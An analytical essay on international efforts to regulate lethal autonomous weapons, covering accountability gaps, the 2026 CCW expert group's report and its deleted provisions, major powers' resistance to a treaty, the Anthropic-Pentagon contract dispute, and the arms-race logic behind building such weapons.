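Criminal responsibility is harder to assign if the fault lay in the software. In this case, the manufacturer tested the drone honestly and reported a low error rate, and the army relied on the tests, but the drone performed much worse in evening light. The officer may have been careless in launching it at dusk, but carelessness is generally not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court. This gap in criminal responsibility can arise even if the machine has no will of its own. The officer's state would still be responsible under international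 law for what its armed forces did, but it might take a long time to admit this.

Sparrow stipulates that his aircraft acted with full knowledge of the situation, and Schmitt starts from an operator whose weapon is known to be unable to distinguish civilians from combatants. After an unobserved attack, investigators have to establish such facts, and they might not be able to tell whether a drone chose the farmers, a remote pilot did, or a shell hit them by chance. Schmitt shows that somebody can be responsible in principle, but a court still needs evidence of what happened.

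New law could help with the problem of evidence more easily than with the philosophical one. It could require armies to keep records of every launch on the ground, where they would survive even if the drone is destroyed, including the target profile, the search area and what the commander knew. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Both would apply even when no individual intended the result.

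### Cheaper, faster and more widely available war

Guterres and Spoljaric fear that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers are at risk. Schmitt replies that the laws of war also exist to protect soldiers and do not oblige an attacker to take risks. He thinks it would be perverse to outlaw a weapon that spares soldiers without putting civilians in more danger.

Schmitt may be right and the worry may still be justified, because he is discussing conduct within a war and the worry is about whether the war happens. But remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of danger. Autonomy also lets one person launch many drones, since they no longer have to fly each one. That may affect how long a war lasts more than whether it starts.

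The arms race argument has better support. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that battles would become too fast for human decisions and that enemies would attack the radio links between weapons and their supervisors. Once one country could fight without human oversight, all the others would have a strong incentive to do the same. Jamming in Ukraine has borne out the prediction about radio links. According to Trabucco and Heller, the United States alone spent $18 billion on research into autonomous weapons between 2016 and 2020. This incentive is also a good reason for a treaty, because an army that would rather keep humans in control is at a disadvantage if it is the only one to do so.

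Autonomous systems could also react to one another before anyone can intervene. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs accelerated a fall of about 9% in the Dow Jones share index. Two opposing automated border defences might escalate a clash in a similar way, and their missile strikes, unlike trades, could not be cancelled afterwards. If each system returned fire after one second and an officer needed 20 seconds to understand what was happening, they would exchange about 20 shots before anyone could order them to stop.

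This is an analogy, though, and long experience with ships' missile-defence guns suggests the opposite, because shooting down an incoming missile leaves little room for escalation. A system that fires back at the launcher is much more dangerous. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would similarly allow full autonomy in some defensive weapons aimed at objects but curb lethal autonomous weapons, along with any future ones that might seriously endanger peace and stability.

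Armed groups are also a concern because the parts are cheap and the software is easy to copy. The Russian drone that struck in Zaporizhzhia carried a commercial computer. The laws of war already bind armed groups in a conflict, but many ignore them, so a new treaty would probably not restrain these groups directly. It could still reduce what they can buy, capture or receive from a friendly government. A ban on stockpiling and transfer would matter most for limiting that supply, but the ICRC left it out of the shorter paragraph it proposed in August 2026. Even a full ban would do little about a group that builds its own weapon from a hobby drone and free image-recognition software.

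### Whether existing law is enough

Schmitt gives the classic case for relying on existing law. That law already bans weapons that nobody can aim at a military target and weapons whose effects nobody can control. Whether any other weapon is lawful depends on where it is used. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert. An autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians at all would likewise be lawful where there are no civilians. He concludes that the existing restrictions are "sufficiently robust" to protect humanitarian values.

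He also argued that a ban was premature, because armies had not fielded any fully autonomous weapons and nobody yet understood the benefits or the dangers. That was reasonable in 2013 but is much less so after the events in Ukraine, even if only some of the reports are accurate. But his legal argument does not depend on the date, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* makes a similar one twelve years later.

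The ICRC agrees that existing law covers autonomous weapons but still wants new rules. These positions are compatible because a general law can apply to a weapon without settling how a commander may use it. The practical issue is what a specific rule would change.

| Situation | Existing law | What a specific rule could add |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that cannot recognise civilians hunts people in a town | Already unlawful | A breach that is easier to prove |
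| The same drone hunts soldiers in an empty desert | Possibly lawful, if it respects surrender and the wounded | A ban |
| A drone searches for tanks for two hours near a main road | Depends on what the commander could foresee | Limits on time, area and targets |
| A strike that nobody observes | No express duty to equip the weapon to record it | Mandatory launch records |
| A software fault that nobody foresaw | Probably no individual crime | Duties for states and manufacturers |

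New law would change little in the town except the evidence. In the desert, it would ban something that may now be legal, and the only good reasons to want that are accepting the dignity argument or doubting that any machine can respect a surrender. Limits on patrols near roads are easier to defend because they give officers an instruction they can follow instead of a judgement that lawyers dispute.

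Schmitt himself doubts that legal reviews of new weapons will do much to hold back autonomous weapons as a class. A government reviewing a weapon asks whether it is lawful in its intended use, but usually leaves aside proportionality and precautions, which depend on the particular attack. If he is right, most of the protection has to come from the commander's judgement at launch, where lawyers disagree most about what the rules require.

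A fixed rule will also sometimes forbid an attack that would have harmed fewer civilians than the alternative, and Schmitt warns that a ban could deprive commanders of a tool for reducing risk. He notes that states have rarely banned a weapon before anyone fielded it. The one recent example is the blinding laser, and states gave up very little by banning it, because a laser that temporarily dazzles an enemy serves much the same purpose.

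A treaty would not stop an army that already ignores the law, and the drone pilots in Kherson broke one of its clearest rules. But a treaty could make violations easier to prove. Investigators who recover a drone can sometimes determine what its software was set to detect. If the law banned autonomous weapons that target people, a target profile for a human body would be strong evidence of a breach, and investigators would not first have to establish what an officer knew at launch.

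## The text that government experts agreed in September 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric wrote in their appeal that the expert group's work, which was still a draft, "forms an ideal basis" for negotiations. The appeal is quoted in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. Ten days after the appeal, the group adopted its final report by consensus. In the week before the adoption, governments removed several of the draft's most demanding rules.

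### The mandate and the rolling text

States created the group in 2016 and have reconvened it every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the CCW's parties told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with "other possible measures". The group had to propose elements for a document rather than write the whole document. Because the instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could both accept the mandate.

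The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, based the discussion on the rolling text, which he first proposed during the group's second session of 2024, combining governments' existing proposals. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024 and May 2025, and UNODA lists others from December 2025 and June 2026. The December version came with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government could reopen a paragraph that all of them had provisionally accepted.

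On 7 July 2026, In den Bosch put the June version into a draft final report. On 11 August he circulated additional wording for discussion and held three rounds of informal consultations on it before the last session.

### The last week

The session opened on 31 August. In den Bosch told delegates that they had the room for only 30 more hours and allowed no general statements, according to the United Nations transcript. On Thursday 3 September he presented a revised draft. Several governments that wanted strong rules accepted it reluctantly and warned against further cuts. Switzerland's delegate called it a minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil's said further dilution would be untenable. Belgium's delegate said, "The only way to build from here is up," according to that day's United Nations transcript.

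More cuts followed. On Friday afternoon In den Bosch "stopped the clock" and asked the parties to return at 7.30 pm. Diplomats stop the clock when they cannot meet a deadline, so that the day does not officially end until they finish. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the parties agreed overnight. This explains why In den Bosch dates the adoption to Friday, while the AFP story in Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

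The experts agreed the text by consensus, which means only that none of the convention's 128 parties objected. Both articles report this as 128 countries agreeing. According to Automated Decision Research, 53 states had spoken for themselves in the session's formal meetings by Friday morning.

The report ends with two recommendations, although, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said in March that he did not envisage any. The first is that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions. The second is that it decide by consensus how the group might continue its work. Neither mentions negotiations. Türkiye's delegate said the wording about later discussions was essential to his country's agreement.

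### Which weapons the report covers

The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained shortly before the adoption that the group understood this wording to apply regardless of a weapon's purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals to define the weapons in those terms but had not adopted them.

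The wording therefore covers a ship's missile-defence gun if it can fire on its own. Read literally, it also covers a drone like the Kargu-2 while a pilot is flying it, because the drone can still attack without one. In Libya, nobody could establish which mode the drone was in. Under this wording, investigators could have decided whether the rules applied without knowing the mode, though they would still have needed it to work out who chose the target.

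In den Bosch also explained how the characterisation applies when people do part of the choosing. Suppose an officer spots a column of six tanks and sends a weapon to attack it. The officer has chosen a "specific group of targets", so the weapon falls outside the characterisation, even if it selects which of the six to hit. If the officer instead sends it to attack any tank it finds in the district, it counts as autonomous, because the officer has chosen only a category of target.

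An army could try to apply the exception too broadly. "The enemy brigade in this valley" is also a formation that officers have identified, even though a weapon searching for that brigade for a day would find most of its targets by itself. The chair's explanation helps to prevent this reading, but he gave it orally and it is not part of the paragraph. Colombia and Ireland have since treated the explanation as part of the outcome.

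The group kept the verb "identify", although Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, had advised the group to drop it. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he points out that people always do some of the identifying before launch, for instance when they build a target profile, so governments could use the verb as an excuse to exclude weapons that belong in the definition.

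The characterisation of autonomous weapons is probably the report's most useful achievement. A treaty needs one before it can prohibit or restrict anything, and the American delegate said that agreement on one had "long eluded us". The paragraph allows governments to change the characterisation later.

### The missing prohibitions

The December 2025 text of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems contained four prohibitions. Two restated well-known law: nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering, and nobody may aim any autonomous weapon at civilians.

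Another paragraph would have prohibited using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. This was the closest the text came to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, and in August the ICRC listed it among the paragraphs that governments had to keep. The adopted report does not contain it. Brazil and the ICRC both complained about this on 8 September, when states discussed the report at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference. Panama's delegate added that nobody should read the report in a way that conflicts with the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons. An attack with uncontrollable effects is still unlawful, but negotiators of a future treaty will have to start without a sentence applying that rule to autonomous weapons.

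The remaining prohibition concerned weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Under the December text, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September because, he said, some governments would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, and "should" might have weakened existing obligations. He suggested that negotiators could return to the subject. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion, and Armenia's delegate wanted the report to address the risk of such weapons ending up in the wrong hands.

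The ICRC's other proposed ban, on autonomous weapons that target people, was in neither the December text nor the July draft, and the group did not add the paragraph that the ICRC offered in August. The appeal's "moral red line" therefore has no equivalent in the text that governments agreed ten days later. The ICRC had warned that police forces might also use autonomous weapons that target people, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort.

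Governments disagree about whether the report still follows the two-tier approach of prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest. France and Spain say that it does, while Cuba's delegate regretted that the approach was missing, according to the United Nations transcript of 8 September. The disagreement seems to be over whether repeating an existing prohibition counts as a tier. If it does, the report keeps both tiers, but the first adds nothing to the law.

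### What people must control

The December text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to put it into practice:

- A responsible chain of command had to operate the weapon, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Users had to be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
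- The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.
- Someone had to be able to deactivate it in time, or it had to be able to destroy or neutralise itself.
- It had to stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

The limit on targets had been removed by July. The ICRC, which had read it as covering only objects that are military by nature, asked unsuccessfully for it to be restored.

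The limit on changes to the mission stayed in the draft almost until the end of the talks. Under the December text, if an army sent a drone to search one valley for tanks and it found none, a person would have had to approve before it moved on to the next valley, where there were villages. On the last Friday afternoon, Türkiye's delegate was still recording how his government understood the paragraph about mission parameters. Four days later, France and Norway listed this limit among the things missing from the report, so states apparently dropped it that Friday night.

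The central phrase also changed, from "human judgement and control" in the earlier drafts to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that software may exercise the control. However, the ICRC welcomed the phrase, and France's delegate said the report reaffirms that humans exercise control over these systems. Italy's delegate noted that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". Türkiye said the words do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

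Norway's delegate, who supports negotiations, said the report lists only some of the measures needed to keep humans in control. He said "where the limits of acceptable autonomy lie" has yet to be determined. After three years of drafting, governments agree that people must keep some control over these weapons, but they have not agreed on how much.

### Testing, legal review and accountability

The following comparison sets two earlier drafts beside the adopted report, as delegations and the ICRC described it on 8 September.

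| Provision | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | No | No | No |
| Ban on use when nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule against making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only military objects as targets | Yes | No | No |
| Human approval of major changes to the mission | Yes | Yes | No |
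| Predictable, reliable and traceable functioning | No | Yes | No |
| Legal review of new weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal review after major modifications | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responsibility stays with people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Predictability and reliability mean that a weapon does what its users expect and keeps doing so. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct afterwards what it did and why. Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had included these requirements, but the December text contains only the weaker idea that users should be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects. The June version set out the requirements explicitly. Some delegations objected that IHL has no agreed meaning for the terms, so on 3 September In den Bosch tried to keep them by adding an explanation of each. The group adopted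 the report without them.

By contrast, the wording on legal reviews became stronger. The December text said that states "should" review new weapons, and by the final Friday this had changed to "must". Türkiye accepted the change on the understanding that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. The stronger word changes little for Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which expressly requires such reviews.

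The loss of reviews after modifications matters more, because software makes weapons easy to modify. An army could review a drone that recognises radars and then, without another review, update it to recognise lorries. France, Ireland and the United States all mentioned this gap on 8 September. The American delegate said the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modified weapons.

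Under the December text, states were to test weapons in realistic simulations and make sure operators understood what the weapons could and could not do. In den Bosch said the adopted report is still based on the requirement that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. But France's delegate said the report lacks technical detail on tests, and Mexico's delegate wanted firmer provisions on testing and on preventing bias. Two passages in the December text also called for training, and no delegation named training among the provisions that had been lost.

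The report affirms that people cannot transfer accountability for their decisions to a machine. It contains less on how to hold them accountable. The December draft required effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that might have broken the law. On 3 September In den Bosch shortened what seems to be the same paragraph to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

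### Who wanted the cuts

In den Bosch referred only to "some delegations" when he explained his deletions, and Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for proposing changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. Neither named the countries. Russia and the United States are obvious candidates, since both oppose new binding rules and, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, argue that existing law is enough.

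The two governments' public statements are consistent with this suspicion. On Thursday the American delegate said that the main remaining task was to make sure the draft stated the law accurately and kept legal rules separate from everything else. A traceability requirement would be hard to defend by that standard, because IHL does not use the term. Russia's delegate welcomed the draft but wanted further adjustments, and said the following week that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control. These statements do not show who asked for any particular deletion, and much of the bargaining took place in informal meetings.

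The consensus rule also favoured governments that wanted a weaker text. A government content with existing law had less to lose if the talks failed, so its objections carried more weight. Switzerland, Brazil and Belgium had all said on Thursday that the text could not become weaker, but none of them blocked the weaker text a day later. Without a report, they would have gone to the Review Conference with three years of drafts that nobody had agreed to.

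### A breakthrough or a missed opportunity

In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result". He said that the group had never been in a stronger position to continue its work, and that every delegation had made difficult concessions. The Dutch government spoke of a significant breakthrough. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report does not fully reflect the progress governments made, but is still a sufficient basis for negotiations. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity but "far from a dead end".

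These judgements differ less than they seem to, because In den Bosch compared the report with what governments had agreed before, while Human Rights Watch compared it with what most of them had been ready to accept. The report is a real advance on the eleven short guiding principles that preceded it. But an army that already obeys the law would have to change very little to follow it, and would have had to change more to follow the December and July drafts.

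Supporters of negotiations could also point to their growing numbers. By the end of 2025, Automated Decision Research had counted 46 states that backed negotiations based on the rolling text. Another 26 joined them in March 2026, many of them through a statement by the African parties, and four more joined during the last session, bringing the total to 76. Of these, 70 are parties to the CCW, or about 55% of its 128 parties. The total is lower than the 130 states that support a legally binding instrument in general because it includes only those willing to start from this text.

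These states endorsed versions that were under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the final cuts, so the figure does not measure support for the adopted report. It is probably still a fair guide to how many states want negotiations. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Cuba criticised the report on 8 September but still described it as a basis for the next step. Several added that negotiators could restore what the group had left out. They could accept a weak starting text as long as real negotiations followed.

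### Weapons that have lost contact

Castellanos-Jankiewicz considers the report a good start but argues that it fails to address weapons operating where nobody can observe them. The report covers human control before and during deployment. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone, he writes, the only control that still counts is what people did before launch, when they chose a type of target without seeing the object the drone would hit. He also objects that the report gives no responsibilities to the companies that build these systems.

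In his analysis of the June draft, Sari divides an attacker's duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the thing about to be hit is that object. People can do the third task before launch, for example by deciding that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets. But they cannot do the fourth for a vehicle the drone finds twenty minutes later, so the drone has to confirm that the vehicle is a launcher and not a civilian van.

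Sari disagrees with the ICRC, which holds that a human must make every legal assessment by the time the weapon is activated. He argues that this view would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not claim. The ICRC could answer that tight limits on targets, area and time let a commander judge all the possible strikes in advance, at least in places without civilian vehicles.

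Sari sees three ways to meet the duties that arise after launch. The weapon can return the decision to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever an attack would raise a question it cannot handle. A jammed drone cannot return the decision to a person. To make the assessment itself, it would have to judge whether civilian harm is excessive, which he considers beyond current systems. Breaking off needs no radio link, but the drone would have to abandon many lawful attacks, including any expected to damage a civilian's car.

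Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that there is a gap, but losing contact widens it rather than creating it. An autonomous weapon picks its own target even when the link works. The link gives someone a chance to stop the attack and often provides a record of what happened.

Limits set before launch can partly make up for the lost chance to intervene. A drone set to stay inside two square kilometres, strike once and shut down after ten minutes will do so even if no one can contact it. The December text named such limits. The ICRC complains that the adopted report lacks the specific operational guidance that people who build and use the weapons need.

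Nothing in the report makes up for the lost record. Traceability would have been the obvious remedy, although a log stored on board is useful only if someone recovers the drone. Sari had also used the deleted requirements as a test for whether an army should hand a verification task to a machine at all. In his view, it should do so only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform the task and account afterwards for how it did. That test matters most when a drone has lost contact, but the adopted report leaves each government to decide whether to apply it.

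## Why major military powers resist a treaty

Several of the governments most opposed to binding rules on autonomous weapons also have the most to gain from building them. The United States, Russia, Israel and India have all resisted a treaty. China has at times supported a ban, but it defined the banned weapons so narrowly that it would give up almost nothing. In public, these governments argue that existing law is enough, that new law is premature, or that each country should set its own limits, and none argues for weapons without limits.

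### The American directive

Ash Carter, then the U.S. deputy secretary of defence, issued the country's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The Biden administration revised it in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each strike. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to a summary by the U.S. Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

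"Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. For a ship's missile-defence gun, it might mean that the captain decides when to switch on automatic mode. For a drone searching for targets over a town, it might mean much more human involvement, or a commander might conclude that choosing the town was enough.

Other parts of the directive are more demanding. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear procedures for switching functions off, and technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) adds, in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, that the directive keeps these weapons within geographical limits and makes them robust against enemy manipulation.

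The Pentagon therefore already asks its own forces for safeguards much like those that governments cut from the Geneva text in September. The United States is more likely to object to a treaty because a president can rewrite a directive when it becomes inconvenient than because such safeguards are unworkable. Donald Trump ordered a rewrite on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day In den Bosch presented his revised draft in Geneva. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

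Trump argued in the memorandum that earlier administrations had slowed the military's use of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He wants "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. But he also ordered that military AI be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An autonomous drone that has lost its radio link would probably not meet that definition.

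Hegseth had already set the direction in a January memo on AI strategy, in which he called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to AI, as quoted in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. He foresees AI agents doing work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent could carry out most of those steps and leave the final approval to an officer, so this need not involve autonomous weapons.

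On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. Many of those drones may have remote pilots, but an army that wants very large numbers of them will not want to train a pilot for each, and would be reluctant to sign a treaty that required it to.

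Some members of Congress want firmer limits. In June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported on a Senate defence bill that would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would put that phrase, which comes from the directive, into law without defining it. It would also require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons.

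In his letter, Gallego argues that caution serves American interests. An enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians or friendly troops in a country that hosts American forces, and that country might then expel those forces. The United States depends on foreign bases more than any rival does, so it has more to lose from such an incident.

### The voluntary alternative

In Geneva, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist. Governments can agree on voluntary norms quickly and revise them as the technology changes, and a government that doubts its rivals' honesty risks little by endorsing them.

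The American record casts doubt on this preference. At the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain, on the responsible use of military AI, only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed the joint declaration. Hiebert lists the United States, China, Russia and Israel among those that refused, although the United States had signed the previous summit's document in 2024. The declaration was not a treaty, so the usual objections to binding law do not explain the refusal.

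### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had also refused to let a supplier set limits. Anthropic, an American AI company, let the military use its language model, Claude, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

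Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Press reports date the blacklisting to 27 February, when the ultimatum ran out. Within hours of the February announcement, according to reports cited by Hiebert, American forces used Claude in operations in Iran to assess intelligence and plan strikes, through a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare did not cover this use, because it was decision support.

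According to Hiebert, Anthropic would not license its models for fully autonomous weapons until it could ensure that they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Better technology could meet that objection, but not the argument from dignity.

OpenAI, a rival company, made a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the blacklisting. OpenAI's head of national security said the deal kept its models in the cloud, where nobody could build them directly into a weapon. The limit matters because a drone cut off by jamming could not use a model in a distant data centre. It would not stop an officer from using the same model to draw up a list of targets.

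Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company by two votes to one, holding that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority accepted that a company could endanger a military that depends on its model if it can influence the model after delivery. Trump's June memorandum had already turned this concern into general policy by requiring that no company be able, without the government's approval, to disable or alter an AI system that American forces rely on.

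On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the government. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

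The phrase "any lawful use" connects the dispute to the treaty talks, although the courts were not deciding whether autonomous weapons are lawful. If a supplier must allow every use the law permits, the law is the only outside limit on what the military does with the product. An American commitment to a ban on weapons that target people would narrow the uses allowed under every such contract at once, without any company having to oppose the Pentagon.

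### Russia, Israel and India

Russia says the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and no new treaty is needed. According to Jurist, it argued in a 2024 working paper for the expert group that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and do so by consensus. Since each government judges its own defence interests, these two conditions together would let any government block an agreement.

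Russian diplomats have sometimes been blunter. According to Hiebert, one said during a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". The war in Ukraine helps explain why, since Russia is fielding AI-guided drones there because jamming defeats piloted ones, and limits on autonomy would weaken its forces now. Russia's appeal to existing law is also less persuasive because its drone pilots violated that law in Kherson.

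Israel has also long argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy may help armies comply with it. Its interests are both military and commercial. Israeli manufacturers have exported the Harpy, and the ICRC's proposed limits would rule out some of the long patrols that make the weapon useful.

India has called a binding treaty premature and wants the subject to stay in the CCW, where it can block a decision. In December 2023, the General Assembly voted to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. India and Russia voted against, and Israel and China abstained. India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, and China is racing to automate its army. But Pakistan also faces a stronger rival and has called for a ban since 2013, so these threats alone do not explain India's position. A country has more reason to resist a ban if it expects to build these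 weapons well than if it only expects to face them.

### China's narrow ban

China's public statements resemble those of Guterres and Spoljaric. In March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies. Jiang replied that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). TRT World quotes him warning against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and against using a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance".

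The details are much less restrictive. In a working paper for the expert group in 2022, China proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of the conditions or the target.
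- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would cover hardly any real weapons. The drones in the reported test near Bakhmut come close, but nothing suggests that they were learning as they flew, so the ban would not cover them either. An army would also have little use for a weapon with all five characteristics, since the weapon might attack its own side. China could therefore support a treaty with such a ban and keep every weapon it is likely to want.

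Hiebert recounts that researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of the Chinese army's procurement requests since 2022 and found it was developing AI to pilot combat vehicles and to "identify and strike targets on land, at sea, and in space". The requests show that the army wants these systems, not that it has them. The researchers suggest that China's leaders may favour machines because they distrust their own officers. More than half of the most senior officers have fallen in purges since 2022.

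### What Trump and Xi agreed in November

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the fourth day of the Review Conference. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC what they had agreed about AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", or SI.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two descriptions of the agreement from Bessent. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first version might cover a drone's choice between two trucks, but the second would not, because striking a truck is not a major operation. The second would also change little, since armies already launch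 major operations only on someone's orders. Even under the first version, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon is arguably involved in whatever it does next.

Other accounts give less detail. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese side said they should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

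Two months earlier, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Such a channel would help if two countries' autonomous systems fired on each other by mistake, but it does not limit which systems either country builds.

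Xi and Joe Biden also set a precedent for a narrow promise in 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) proposed further steps to prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. The nuclear promise restricted them little because neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine, but promising not to let drones choose their own targets would restrict both armies much more.

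### Why each side builds

Even governments that would prefer a world without these weapons may feel forced to build them. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes its rival less safe, so the rival does the same.

The table shows two states, A and B, that can each restrain themselves or build autonomous weapons that target people. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented.

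| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

States A and B both prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to an arms race, worth 1 to each. If A expects B to hold back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back, so it builds. If A expects B to build, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back, so it still builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and each gets 1 instead of 3.

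These payoffs may overstate the temptation to build. If the weapons are unreliable, or a state would lose allies by building them, building alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. A then does better to hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. In that case the obstacle is distrust, and talks, shared information and even a voluntary declaration could help.

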